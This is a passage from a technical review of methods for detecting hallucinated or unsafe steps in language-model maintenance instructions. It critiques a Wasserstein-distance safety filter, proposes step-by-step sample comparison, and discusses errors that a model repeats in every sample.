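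A large distance shows that two embeddings differ, because the average difference between their sorted values can never exceed the average difference position by position, but a small distance is only weak evidence that they are similar. In the unsafe-content layer, a misleadingly small distance makes a harmless sentence seem to match a dangerous one, which causes a false alarm. In the hallucination layer, it makes an invented step seem consistent with the other responses, so the layer doesn't flag it.

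### The hallucination layer

The main text of the February paper describes only the unsafe-content layer. The October version explains the hallucination layer, which relies on the same assumption as SelfCheckGPT, that inconsistent answers suggest a hallucination.

The system generates $N$ responses and computes the Wasserstein distance between them. It then applies two limits. The first, 0.0042, is the greatest acceptable "variance" of sentence similarity, which in context seems to mean a distance. The second, 40%, is the minimum share of sentences that must exceed the first limit before the system reports a hallucination. Walker and colleagues don't write this as a formula, but the most natural reading is that response $s_i$ counts as hallucinated if

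$$\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbf{1}\left[W(s_i,s_j)>0.0042\right]\ \ge\ 0.40$$

$\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. With ten responses, each is compared with the other nine, and four or more distances above the limit are enough to flag it.

The result for the cabinet depends on whether embedding distance can separate one waiting time from another. If it can, each of the four sentences with 5 minutes is far from six others, each with 15 minutes is far from seven, and each with 10 minutes is far from eight. The sentence with no wait is far from all nine others. The rule therefore flags all ten sentences. This is a useful warning that the waiting time is a guess, but the October paper doesn't specify what the system should do when no response is left.

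Now suppose the embeddings of "5 minutes", "10 minutes" and "15 minutes" are all less than 0.0042 apart. The sentence with no wait is still far from the other nine, so the rule flags it. The other nine pass because each is far from only one sentence, even though six of them give the wrong waiting time.

The second outcome is more likely because the distance is so coarse. It also looks just like the October paper's only evidence for the rule, an illustration in which nine of ten sentences are acceptable and the tenth is a hallucination. *Using Large Language Models to Recommend Repair Actions for Offshore Wind Maintenance*, a poster by Walker, Rothon and colleagues for the 2024 DeepWind conference, describes an earlier form of the same layer with the same kind of illustration. One example can show how the rule works but not how often it misses errors or raises false alarms. The limit of 0.0042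 applies only to that example, and Walker and colleagues expect to tune it for each application.

The limit may also be too high. In the tests of the unsafe-content layer, a Wasserstein threshold of 0.00135 wrongly flagged nearly half of the safe sentences. If one close match in the dictionary is enough to flag a sentence, each of these safe sentences was within 0.00135 of an unsafe one. The hallucination layer's limit is three times as large, so such a pair would count as consistent.

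The October paper goes on to define a combined metric for hallucination. Let $h_i$ be the model's response to input $i$ and $f_i$ the correct answer. The metric uses every deviation $r_{ij}$ of a response $h_i$ from a correct answer $f_j$, and a "fidelity" score for each response:

$$F_i=\frac{1}{1+\text{Deviation}(h_i,f_i)}$$

With a threshold $\theta$, $C_R$ is the share of all the deviations that are below $\theta$, and $C_F$ is the share of fidelity scores above $1-\theta$. The final metric is their weighted sum:

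$$M=w_R\,C_R+w_F\,C_F$$

A technician can't compute this metric because it requires the correct answers, and anyone who had those could look up the right waiting time directly. The metric could still be used to evaluate a model on questions with known answers, but it can give a flawless model a low score because it also compares each response with the correct answers to all the other questions. If a model answers ten unrelated questions perfectly, only 10 of the 100 deviations are small, so $C_R$ is 0.10 while $C_F$ is 1, and with equal weights the model scores 0.55. Walker and colleagues don't report any values of the metric.

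### Tests of the unsafe-content layer

All the measured results concern the unsafe-content layer. For the main test, ChatGPT wrote 2,400 sentences about offshore wind maintenance and labelled each one safe or unsafe. The dictionary used 400 of the 2,000 unsafe sentences, and the test set combined the other 1,600 with all 400 safe ones. The table shows the lowest and highest thresholds listed for each measure. The last column averages the two columns before "Overall accuracy", so that safe and unsafe sentences have equal weight.

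| Method and threshold | Unsafe sentences flagged | Safe sentences passed | Overall accuracy | Equal-weight accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity, 0.6 | 86.1% | 77.3% | 84.35% | 81.7% |
| Cosine similarity, 0.75 | 31.0% | 98.8% | 44.55% | 64.9% |
| Wasserstein distance, 0.001275 | 54.9% | 69.5% | 57.85% | 62.2% |
| Wasserstein distance, 0.00135 | 72.3% | 51.5% | 68.1% | 61.9% |
| Flagging everything | 100% | 0% | 80% | 50% |

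Because 80% of the test sentences were unsafe, flagging every sentence would give an overall accuracy of 80%. Cosine similarity did only slightly better, with 84.35% at its best listed threshold. The best Wasserstein result was well below 80%, at 68.1%. Walker and colleagues point out that the data set was unbalanced but don't give the 80% baseline.

Equal weighting is fairer to both measures. With it, cosine similarity separated safe from unsafe sentences, while the Wasserstein distance did so only weakly. The higher Wasserstein threshold also brought no improvement under equal weighting. It raised accuracy from 57.85% to 68.1% only because it flagged more sentences of both kinds and most of the sentences were unsafe.

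Even the best cosine setting passed 222 of the 1,600 unsafe sentences and flagged 91 of the 400 safe ones. The best Wasserstein setting passed 444 unsafe sentences and flagged 194 safe ones. The best cosine result came at the lowest threshold in the table, so a lower threshold might have done better.

A second test used ten categories of maintenance advice with a separate threshold for each. The October paper gives these accuracies:

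| Category | Cosine similarity | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural compliance | 87.5% | 50.0% |
| Emergency procedures | 92.5% | 75.0% |
| Personal protective equipment | 67.5% | 52.5% |
| Risk assessment | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| Communication protocols | 67.5% | 62.5% |
| Environmental awareness | 62.5% | 70.0% |
| Equipment handling | 67.5% | 75.0% |
| Training and certification | 70.0% | 60.0% |
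| Regulatory compliance | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| Incident reporting | 82.5% | 85.0% |
| Average | 78.3% | 67.5% |

Cosine similarity was more accurate than the Wasserstein distance in seven of the ten categories, but the Wasserstein distance had the higher average AUROC (which the paper calls AUC), at 0.78 compared with 0.725. The AUROC for the Wasserstein distance ranged from 0.65 for emergency procedures to 0.98 for risk assessment. For cosine similarity, it ranged from 0.4 for emergency procedures to 0.98 for regulatory compliance.

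The spacing of the thresholds may account for part of this reversal, because accuracy depends on one threshold while AUC covers all of them. For the category tests in the February paper, Walker and colleagues tried Wasserstein thresholds from 0.001 to 0.005 in steps of 0.0005. In the main test, moving the threshold by 0.000075 had raised the share of unsafe sentences flagged from 55% to 72%. The steps in the category tests were nearly seven times as wide and could easily have skipped the best setting. That would explain why the Wasserstein distance did no better than chance on procedural compliance, with an accuracy of 50%, although its AUC was at least 0.65 in every category.

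For emergency procedures, cosine distance has a reported accuracy of 92.5% but an AUC of 0.4, and the wide steps between possible values in a small sample can't explain the mismatch. The accuracies fit 40 sentences per category, as in the February paper, not the 20 given in October, so 37 of 40 sentences were on the correct side of the threshold. If 20 were safe and 20 unsafe, the AUC must be at least 0.85. Either one of the figures is wrong or they come from different sentences or scores. Replacing 0.4 with 0.85 would raise the cosine average to 0.77, almost level with the Wasserstein distance, so the AUCs are weak evidence that the Wasserstein distance is better.

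The accuracies are probably higher than the methods would achieve on new sentences, because Walker and colleagues chose each threshold on the same sentences they used to measure accuracy. This matters a great deal with only 40 sentences. If a method gave random scores to 20 safe and 20 unsafe sentences, the best possible threshold would still have an average accuracy of about 59%. The small sample also makes each result imprecise. Even with a threshold fixed in advance, 27 correct out of 40 (67.5%) would be compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 52% to 80%.

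The sentences poorly represent the technician's problem. One labelled unsafe is "No fall protection measures should be required as the gearbox is away from hatches", and one labelled safe is "PPE is mandatory for all aspects of repair tasks". These are general statements about safety, with no sequence of steps, and nobody checked whether ChatGPT had labelled them correctly. The dictionary and the test sentences also came from the same model, so they probably share phrasing that real recommendations wouldn't have.

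### Embedding distance in later tests

Later studies have tested whether distances between embeddings can reveal hallucinations, though not in procedures. *Sample Transform Cost-Based Training-Free Hallucination Detector for Large Language Models* (Ding, Hu and Fan, 2026) is the closest to the Hull proposal. Its method also generates ten responses and computes the Wasserstein distance between every pair, but it represents each response as a set of points, one for each token. Each point's coordinates come from the model's internal state when it generated that token.

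This avoids the problem with sorting, because moving a value from one coordinate to another moves the point. For example, the points (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1, 0.9) are 1.27 apart. The calculation still ignores token order, except to the extent that each token's internal state reflects its context.

The score for a prompt is the average distance between its ten responses. Ding and colleagues tested this score on five open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, using two sets of reading-comprehension questions, a set of mathematics problems and a set of news summaries. The average AUROC for each model was between 0.70 and 0.74. The discrete version of semantic entropy averaged between 0.69 and 0.72 on the same responses, which was 0.01 to 0.04 lower, depending on the model. Results were weakest on the summaries, the longest answers in the test, with AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.69.

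These figures suggest that the Wasserstein distance can be a reasonable signal if the embeddings keep their structure. They don't validate SafeLLM's layer, which uses one embedding per sentence and a fixed limit. Ding and colleagues' method also gives only one score per prompt, so a technician couldn't use it to identify which step to doubt. It needs access to the model's internal states, or to those of a second model that reads the responses.

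Ricco, Onofri and colleagues (2026) studied sentence embeddings, which SafeLLM also uses, in *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations*. They asked ten open models 200 questions about events in 2020 and 2022, and collected 150 responses to each question from each model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the responses as correct or hallucinated, and its labels matched human judgement for 87.9% of a sample of 1,000.

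Correct responses to a question tended to be closer to each other than hallucinated ones were, as the Hull proposal assumes, but the difference was small. The distance between a correct and a hallucinated response was on average only 1.13 times the distance between two responses of the same kind, and the ranges overlapped heavily. A single distance limit would therefore either pass many hallucinations or flag many correct responses. The study measured straight-line distance, which takes positions into account, so sorting did not cause the overlap.

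Ricco and colleagues separated the two groups much better by using labelled responses to find the direction in the embedding space along which the groups differed most, which raised the ratio from 1.13 to 7.26. With two-thirds of the responses to a question labelled, they classified the rest with an average accuracy of 87.2%, and most of the benefit came from the first 30 to 60 labels. This is a practical way to sort thousands of responses to one question, but it doesn't help the technician, who would have to know the correct waiting time to label the first 30.

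### The case for further work

Walker and colleagues acknowledge that their results are preliminary. In the February paper, they describe them as "somewhat volatile" and highly dependent on the sentences ChatGPT produced, especially those in the unsafe dictionary. They tested only a limited range of thresholds, and they note that nobody had validated the sentences for use in the industry. In the October paper, they add that other sentence encoders need testing and conclude that cosine similarity did better in most categories, with "some sign" that the Wasserstein distance has potential.

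Walker and colleagues argue for continuing with the Wasserstein distance because it followed the same trends as cosine similarity and was more accurate in three categories. Those three results are weak support, since the margins were 7.5, 7.5 and 2.5 percentage points, or three, three and one sentences out of 40. They argue more convincingly that such a system is needed. The October paper cites a survey of safety data sets for language models, most of which covered toxicity, discrimination, privacy and misinformation. Walker and colleagues found no data sets in the survey for instructions that could cause injury.

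In the poster, a manager reviews each recommendation against the alarms that led to it, and the model learns from the manager's feedback. Walker and colleagues expect this to improve accuracy over time and so reduce reliance on human judgement. The tests so far don't justify relying less on human judgement, because none measured how often the hallucination layer catches a wrong recommendation.

Better data would make that measurement possible. At the time of the October paper, the group was working with engineers to add a clear repair action to each type of alarm in the Teesside records, and was retraining its model for an industrial case study with EDF. The group has since developed RAGuard, which retrieves documents for the model to work from.

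## Checking a procedure for wrong, misplaced and missing steps

The detectors described so far score a word, a sentence or a whole answer. A technician also needs to know whether the steps are in a safe order and whether any are missing, which requires comparing whole procedures step by step.

### Why a procedure is harder to check than a biography

Many tests of these detectors used biographies, in which one claim rarely depends on another. If a biography gives the wrong birthplace, its account of the person's career can still be right. In the cabinet procedure, opening the cabinet is safe only if the supply is off and the capacitors have discharged. An error in step 3 therefore makes step 4 dangerous, even though step 4 is worded correctly.

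The share of correct statements is also a poor guide to whether a procedure is safe. A thirty-step procedure is 97% correct even if one step gives a dangerous waiting time. Removing "not" from "Do not touch the terminals" changes only one of the five words but reverses the instruction.

Correct procedures also differ from each other more than correct biographies do. Two biographies of one person should agree on the date of birth, but two technicians can do a job well with different tools, in a different order or with a different number of steps. In an example from Rahmani and colleagues, the published instructions for checking how long a Linux computer has been running use the command "uptime -p". A model's version left out "-p", which changes only the format of the output, and the automated judge accepted it. Counting missing words would not distinguish this harmless omission from leaving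 the cornstarch out of cake flour.

### Splitting the response into step claims

The method below combines parts of published detectors with simple counting. It first splits the response and every sample into step claims. Each step claim describes a single action in five fields: the action, its object, any value, any condition, and its position in the procedure.

Suppose one sample contains the sentence "After 15 minutes, if the warning lamp is out, open the cabinet and test that the terminals are dead." It holds three step claims:

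| Position | Action | Object | Value | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Wait | Capacitors | 15 minutes | None |
| 4 | Open | Cabinet | None | Warning lamp is out |
| 5 | Test | Terminals | No voltage | None |

A "not" is part of the action, so "open" and "do not open" are different actions. The value should include its unit and whether it is a minimum, a maximum or an exact figure. The position is the step's place in the order the technician carries them out, which can differ from the order of the words. For example, "Open the cabinet after waiting 15 minutes" mentions the opening first, but the technician waits first.

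A single numbered line can contain more than one step, so numbering is an unreliable way to identify steps. When Chang and colleagues asked models how to sell a share in a jointly owned apartment, Claude Opus 4.5 included the co-owners' waiting period in the step for preparing the sale document, which was to be done "after the statutory waiting period expires". The judge accepted this, but a program that treated each numbered line as one action could have reported the wait as missing. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) criticise step-by-step checkers for relying on clear boundaries between steps, which free text often lacks.

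A language model can do the splitting, but it may also change the text, for instance from an odd "5 minutes" to a more usual "15 minutes". It is safer to have the model copy the exact words for each field, then confirm with ordinary code that they occur in the original. Min and colleagues had a similar problem when they asked models to quote the errors in a solution, because the models could paraphrase or slightly expand the quotations. They had a model revise the quotations until each matched the original text, which recovered 98.1% of them.

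### Matching steps across samples

Next, the program looks in every sample for a match to each step claim. Two claims match if they describe the same action on the same object, even if their values, conditions or positions differ. If the values also had to match, "Wait 5 minutes" would not match "Wait 15 minutes", and the program would report one invented step and one missing step instead of a disagreement about the time.

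*HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, uses a simpler comparison of claims. It takes five answers to the same question at temperature 0.7, splits each into a set of claims $\mathcal{S}(R)$, and measures the overlap between every pair of answers:

$$\text{Agree}(R_j,R_k)=\frac{\lvert \mathcal{S}(R_j)\cap \mathcal{S}(R_k)\rvert}{\lvert \mathcal{S}(R_j)\cup \mathcal{S}(R_k)\rvert}$$

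The hallucination score is 1 minus the average agreement. Suppose one answer has the five steps of the cabinet response, and another changes the wait to 15 minutes and adds the dead test. They share four of seven distinct claims, so their agreement is 0.57. The missing test correctly lowers the agreement, but the number doesn't show whether the difference is a missing step, a wrong value or a harmless extra. Order has no effect, so two answers with the same five steps in opposite orders have an agreement of 1.

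Embeddings can produce a shortlist of possible matches, but the final decision shouldn't be based on them alone. Rahmani and colleagues used embeddings to find wrong steps for their multiple-choice questions. They searched other procedures for the steps most similar to the correct one and often found the same action with different details. A matching program that accepted the closest embedding could therefore accept a step with the wrong details. A language model given both steps in context is better at deciding whether they match, provided it can match one step to several. For example, "Isolate the cabinet" may cover both switching off the supply and locking the isolator.

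The judge may also answer "yes" too readily. Burdisso and colleagues checked for this in human annotators by sometimes showing them a false description of what had gone wrong in a conversation. They compared how often annotators confirmed true and false descriptions to see how much of the agreement was genuine. The program can do the same by mixing in questions about whether a sample contains a step that is certainly absent, such as draining the oil from the fan. If the judge often answers "yes" to these questions, its matches are not reliable.

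### Scoring values and conditions

Once the steps are matched, the program can count agreement separately for each field. Nine of the ten samples include the cabinet's wait, so the step has strong support. Four of those nine agree with its time of 5 minutes, and the other five give a different time. Separate counts are more useful than the single score of 0.55 because they show the technician that waiting is probably right but the time needs checking.

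A step may also lack a value it needs. Chang and colleagues describe a recipe for glazed nuts in which the model left out the cooking times, when to use high or low heat, and when the lid should be on. The judge counted this as a critical failure. A sentence-by-sentence check can easily miss such gaps, since "Wait 15 minutes for the capacitors to discharge" entails "Wait for the capacitors to discharge". If the response contained only the vaguer sentence, all nine samples that include a wait would support it, but the technician still wouldn't know how long to wait. The program should flag an empty value field when most of the matching steps in the samples have a value.

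Some samples may refer the reader to a better source, as in "Wait for the time shown on the warning label". This instruction may be the safest answer in the set, but it neither supports nor contradicts a 5-minute wait, so it needs to be counted separately.

Conditions should be checked in the same way. Suppose six samples include an instruction to open the cabinet only when the warning lamp is out. If the response gives no condition, it omits a safeguard. If its instruction is to open the cabinet when the lamp is *on*, it contradicts the samples, although almost every word is the same. Averaging the scores of all the fields would hide both errors, so the program should report the worst field of each step.

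You can check without samples whether the values and descriptions in a response agree from one step to the next. Chang and colleagues give the example of instructions to cut a board into five equal pieces and later stack them with the smallest at the bottom and the largest on top. Such a contradiction shows that at least one of the steps is wrong, even if every sample repeats it.

### Checking the order by counting pairs

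Suppose the third and fourth steps of the cabinet response were swapped, so that the technician opened the cabinet and then waited. Each sentence would be unchanged, so a detector that scored sentences in isolation would give the same result.

To find this error, the program takes two steps at a time and counts how often each comes first in the samples. The counts below are invented, like the rest of the example.

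| Step A | Step B | A first | B first | A or B absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off the supply | Open the cabinet | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait | Open the cabinet | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Test the terminals | Replace the fan | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Unpack the new fan | Switch off the supply | 3 | 3 | 4 |

If the response puts step $a$ before step $b$, the share of samples that disagree is

$$D(a,b)=\frac{n(b\text{ before }a)}{n(a\text{ before }b)+n(b\text{ before }a)}$$

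where $n$ is the number of samples with that order. Samples that lack either step don't count. For the faulty response, which opens the cabinet before the wait, the disagreement is 8/9, or 0.89. For the original response it is 1/9, or 0.11. The new fan can be unpacked before or after switching off, and the even split suggests that this order doesn't matter.

One misplaced step can reverse many pairs. If the response listed "Switch off the supply" last instead of first, the program would find four reversed pairs, all containing that step. It would be clearer to show the reader one warning about the step than a separate warning for each pair.

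Long procedures need a stricter rule because they contain many pairs of steps. Five steps make 10 pairs, and thirty make 435. If nine samples contain both steps in a pair and either order is equally likely, the chance that at least eight contradict the response's order is about 2%. If a hundred of the 435 pairs have no natural order, about two will be wrongly flagged by chance.

The counts show what the model usually writes, which may not be required. For example, most samples might unpack the fan first even though nothing depends on doing so. Asking a model whether one step has to come before another can remove some of these false alarms, but models are unreliable at ordering steps. In Rahmani and colleagues' tests, the best model reproduced the published order for 86.8% of procedures with only two steps, though some of the other 13.2% may have been valid alternatives. A person still needs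 to decide when a disputed order involves electricity.

Counting pairs does have an advantage over comparing complete sequences, because it still uses most of the information in a nearly correct sample that a complete comparison would reject. On procedures with nine or more steps, the same model matched the whole published order only a third of the time, but its answers were often nearly right, with an average closeness to that order of 76.6 out of 100.

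### Finding a missing step

A check that scores only the sentences in the response can't find an omission, and an omission may even improve the score. Suppose all ten samples support three of the five steps in the cabinet response, nine support the isolator step and one doesn't mention it, and the waiting time has its earlier score of 0.55. If a silent sample counts as 0.5, the average for the five steps is 0.12. Leaving out the wait would make the procedure more dangerous, but it would appear safer because removing its most doubtful sentence would lower the average to 0.01.

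The solution is to reverse the comparison and start from the samples:

1. Collect the step claims from all the samples and group those that match.
2. Count how many samples contain each step.
3. Remove the steps that the response also contains.
4. Flag the remaining steps that occur in enough samples.

For a step $s$ that is absent from the response, the score is its share of the $N$ samples:

$$G(s)=\frac{\text{number of samples that contain }s}{N}$$

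Eight of the ten cabinet samples include a step to test that the terminals are dead. The response omits it, so the missing step scores 0.8. The response might also omit labelling the wires, which appears in four samples, and wiping the fan grille, which appears in one. If the threshold is half of the samples, the program flags only the missing test. If the order counts show that all eight samples put the test after opening the cabinet and before replacing the fan, the warning can include that position for the technician. The program shouldn't add the step to the response, because the samples may be wrong too.

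A threshold of one half works for steps the model usually includes. If the model includes the dead test in 80% of its answers, the chance that at least five of ten samples contain it is over 99%. If it includes the test in only 30% of its answers, the chance drops to 15%. Flagging any step that occurs in at least two samples would raise the chance to 85%, but would also flag many optional steps. A sensible compromise is to use the lower threshold only for steps that isolate, test, ventilate, support or protect, and one half for everything else.

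Differences in length can cause false alarms. If the samples are more detailed than the response, they will contain more steps, and the response will seem incomplete. It is better to ask for every necessary action and let the number of steps vary, because a model asked for a fixed number could meet the limit by leaving out a safety check.

### When two methods are both right

Suppose the technician asks how to change the cabinet's air filter, which can be done in two ways. In six of the ten samples, the technician unclips a grille on the outside and slides the filter out without opening the cabinet. In the other four, the technician switches off the supply, opens the cabinet and unscrews the filter from the inside.

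The response uses the second method but omits switching off the supply before opening the cabinet and unscrewing the filter. Comparing it with all ten samples gives a misleading result. The program flags "Unclip the grille" as missing because six samples contain it, and finds that six samples don't support opening the cabinet. But it doesn't flag the missing "Switch off the supply", because only four samples, fewer than half, include it.

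The comparison improves if the program first groups the samples by method and uses only the group that matches the response. All four samples in that group open the cabinet and unscrew the filter, so those steps have full support, and the grille is no longer relevant. All four also switch off the supply, so that missing step now has a score of 1, and the false alarms that hid this dangerous omission are gone.

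The program should group samples by the main tools, parts and way of reaching the equipment, and never by values or safety steps. If it grouped the original cabinet samples by waiting time, the response would join the four samples that give 5 minutes, and its group would agree completely. This would hide the disagreement even though no one had checked the manual.

Smaller groups also provide weaker evidence. When four out of four samples contain a step, the model could still include that step as little as 40% of the time when it uses that method (95% confidence interval). The technician can ask for more samples and name the method in the prompt, for example "by opening the cabinet". If the response matches none of the groups, or combines steps from two methods, the whole procedure needs review.

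A technician can reduce the problem from the start by asking a more specific question that gives the exact model of the cabinet, the available tools and the part to be replaced. Chang and colleagues similarly rewrote each goal to state its constraints and listed the tools and materials, because a vague goal allows too many valid procedures.

### How often models write faulty procedures

Chang and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on how often such a check would be needed. They extracted 351,162 procedures from 980,000 web pages and kept 7,000 for testing, 500 from each of 14 topics. They gave each model a goal, a list of resources and the required number of steps. An automated judge compared the model's procedure with the published one and checked for critical failures, which are errors serious enough to stop someone from achieving the goal or to make the instructions unusable.

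GPT-5 produced procedures without a critical failure 68.0% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 64.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 56.1%. The failures included omissions, wrong or missing values, unsafe actions and steps that contradicted each other. Longer procedures failed more often. For GPT-5, each additional step multiplied the odds of success by 0.85, so five more steps would lower a 68% chance of success to about 48%. Industrial and electronics topics were harder than most, even after allowing for length.

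Refusals and errors that would merely spoil a recipe both counted as failures, so these figures don't give the rate of dangerous errors. The judge agreed with the majority of human annotators on 80.5% of a test set, and it tended to favour wordier answers. People also found the task difficult. In early trials, many annotators either treated every difference from the published procedure as critical or overlooked obvious failures in fluent text. After better training, their agreement on whether a procedure contained a failure was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.59, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their agreement on where the first failure occurred was only 0.31, which will make it hard to measure how well any detector locates a faulty step.

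Models may also do worse on procedures they haven't seen before. Rahmani and colleagues compared 214 procedures published in 2026 with their main set, adjusting for topic and length. The share of complete procedures without a critical failure was on average 16.2 percentage points lower for the 2026 set. The two sets differed in other ways, so memorisation may not explain the whole difference, but the result is a reason for caution with newly released equipment.

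Laboratory work is closer to the technician's situation. In *LabSafety Bench*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested 19 models on 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 scenarios from biology, chemistry and physics laboratories. Experts checked the questions, many of which GPT-4o had drafted. GPT-4o answered up to 86.6% of the text-only multiple-choice questions correctly, but even the strongest models were weaker on equipment use and electrical safety.

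The scenarios were harder because the models had to list the hazards themselves. No model scored above 70%. The average was 70.3% for the most common hazards but 52.9% for hazards caused by improper operation. In one scenario, students heated flammable solvents in open containers. GPT-4o listed several ways a fire could start but omitted burns from hot containers and the health effects of the vapour. A procedure based on that answer could warn repeatedly about fire but omit protection against hot containers and vapour.

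GPT-4o mini scored highest for identifying hazards, at 67.9%, partly because it listed more of them. When Zhou and colleagues required every model to list exactly three, five or ten, GPT-4o did better. Giving models retrieved safety documents often lowered their scores, perhaps because general information distracted them from the details of the scenario. These models are old, and the benchmark tests knowledge of hazards rather than written procedures. Like Chang and colleagues' results, it measures how often models make mistakes, not how well samples reveal them.

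### Tests of detectors on steps and advice

The following studies test whether a model or program can find a faulty step, but none compares a response with further samples.

Rahmani and colleagues replaced one step in each procedure with a similar-looking step from another procedure on the same topic. Gemini 3 Flash did best, identifying the replacement 71.1% of the time. In another test, they removed a step, marked the gap and offered four candidates to fill it. The same model chose the right one 78.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A real omission is harder to find because the checker doesn't know in advance whether a step is missing, or where.

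Some models that wrote good procedures were poor at this task. Qwen3 32B, an open model, wrote procedures without a critical failure 73.8% of the time but chose the missing step only 30.5% of the time. Writing good instructions is therefore weak evidence that a model can check them for gaps. This is a reason to count steps across samples instead of asking the model whether anything is missing.

*SafeText* (Levy, Allaway and colleagues, 2022) shows why token probabilities and NLI classifiers aren't enough to judge safety on their own. It collected 367 everyday scenarios, each with safe and unsafe advice written by people. GPT-2 gave the safe advice a lower perplexity in only 44% of the scenarios, so choosing the more probable advice would have been worse than chance. Three NLI classifiers labelled between 67% and 90% of the unsafe advice as neutral towards the scenario, which shows that they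 don't detect danger unless the text they compare the advice with makes it explicit. They might still detect a contradiction between two waiting times, because the study compared advice with a scenario, not with other answers.

GPT-3 did better when Levy and colleagues asked it directly whether the advice could cause harm. It identified 75.9% of the unsafe advice as unsafe and 88.8% of the safe advice as safe. One piece of advice it wrongly called safe was to spray WD-40, a lubricant, on squeaking brake discs. The models are long outdated, and each item was a single piece of advice without a sequence of steps.

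Min and colleagues tested a newer kind of detector on step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems. Four models marked the errors in solutions by GPT-4o mini, and the researchers combined the marks into a score for each token. They then trained small models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, to predict these scores from the problem and the solution. The detector doesn't use further samples or the token probabilities of the model that wrote the solution.

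The reference labels for testing came from GPT-5 and o3 for mathematics, and from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for programming. The table gives the largest detector's F1 on the tokens of faulty solutions, first with training on mathematics alone, then with training on mathematics and code from both writing models.

| Test set and writing model | Mathematics only | Mathematics and code |
|---|---|---|
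| Mathematics, GPT-4o mini | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Programming, GPT-4o mini | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Mathematics, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Programming, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.22 | 0.68 |

In correct mathematics solutions by GPT-4o mini, the detector passed 98.7% of the tokens. At that rate, it would wrongly flag two or three tokens in a correct 200-token procedure. Its performance depended heavily on the subject and on the model that wrote the text, so a detector trained on mathematics could do much worse on maintenance instructions.

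A reader can often find a mistake in a calculation by working through it, because the problem contains the necessary information. But a reader cannot tell from the step "Wait 5 minutes for the capacitors to discharge" that the time given in the manual is 15 minutes. Training a detector on maintenance procedures would help only if its training data included the correct values for the equipment, or if wrong values tended to occur in recognisable contexts.

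A limited search of papers published since 2025 found no direct test of a sampling-based detector on written procedures with known errors. The counts described here rely on the same assumption as SelfCheckGPT, and the examples show which errors they could detect. How often they would detect a wrong value, a misplaced step or an omission in real maintenance instructions is unknown.

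## Errors the model repeats in every sample

A repeated error is a wrong statement that the model gives in all or nearly all of its samples. Methods that compare samples can't find these errors, because they rely on wrong answers varying. If all ten cabinet samples gave the wait as 5 minutes instead of the 15 in the manual, every one of these methods would pass the step. The SelfCheckGPT score would be 0, the samples would form a single group with a semantic entropy of 0, and their embeddings would lie close together.

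### Why more samples help so little

Suppose the model gives a particular wrong waiting time with probability $q$ in each answer. If the samples are independent, the probability that all $N$ contain it is $q^N$.

| Probability of the wrong value, $q$ | All 10 samples repeat it | All 20 samples repeat it | Samples needed for a 95% chance that at least one differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | under 0.01% | 5 |
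| 0.9 | 35% | 12% | 29 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 82% | 299 |
| 0.999 | 99% | 98% | 2,995 |

In ten samples, a model usually repeats a firmly learned error every time, and finding a single answer that differs may take hundreds of samples. A wrong guess with a probability of 0.5 almost never appears in all ten.

A single differing sample may not trigger a warning. If a detector flags a value only when at least three of ten samples contradict it, it catches an error with $q = 0.9$ about 7% of the time. Drawing 100 samples doesn't solve this, because about ten would differ, which is still one in ten. The extra samples only make the estimate of $q$ more precise, and a value that appears in 90% of the samples looks well supported.

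### How detectors perform on repeated errors

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured this weakness on trivia and science questions. They counted a wrong answer at temperature 0 as a repeated error if 15 more samples at temperature 0.5 all had the same meaning. Some of these errors might have varied at temperature 1, where samples differ more. The researchers tested each detector on correct answers mixed with repeated errors, and separately on correct answers mixed with errors that varied. The table gives the range of AUROCs over four open models and two question sets.

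| Detector | Repeated errors | Varying errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Token probabilities | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| P(True) | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Classifier on internal states, trained on the other question set | 0.69–0.79 | 0.86–0.92 |

Semantic entropy fails on this test largely because repeated errors are defined as those whose samples don't vary. Its scores fall below 0.5 because some correct answers do vary and so look more doubtful than the errors. The results for token probabilities and P(True) are more informative, because these methods don't depend on disagreement among samples. They also did much worse on repeated errors, so switching to one of them is only a partial solution.

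Tan and colleagues also compared nine Qwen and Llama models from 2024, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many repeated errors as smaller ones, or slightly more. If the pattern holds for newer models, sampling will miss a growing share of their errors.

### Where a repeated error comes from

Tan and colleagues suggest misconceptions in the training data and biases from later training as possible causes, but acknowledge that nobody has settled the question. Causes like these could lead the cabinet model to give 5 minutes every time.

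The model could repeat an error in every sample because it learned a common misconception. If thousands of forum posts repeat the rule of thumb that capacitors are safe after 5 minutes, the model may give that time for almost any electrical cabinet.

The value could also be out of date. Suppose the manufacturer fitted larger capacitors last year and raised the wait from 5 to 15 minutes. The old manual has been online for longer and probably appears more often in the training text. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, asked three small models 500 time-sensitive questions each. Accuracy was 22.9% for facts from before the models' training cutoff but only 2.0% for facts classed as "post-2025". Token entropy detected these errors fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.77, so entropy was often higher when the models lacked recent information. Errors about a revised manual may be harder to detect, because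 the model can assign a high probability to the old value.

The model may also have learned the 5 minutes from the manual of a similar cabinet, in which case every sample repeats a figure that is correct only for that cabinet.

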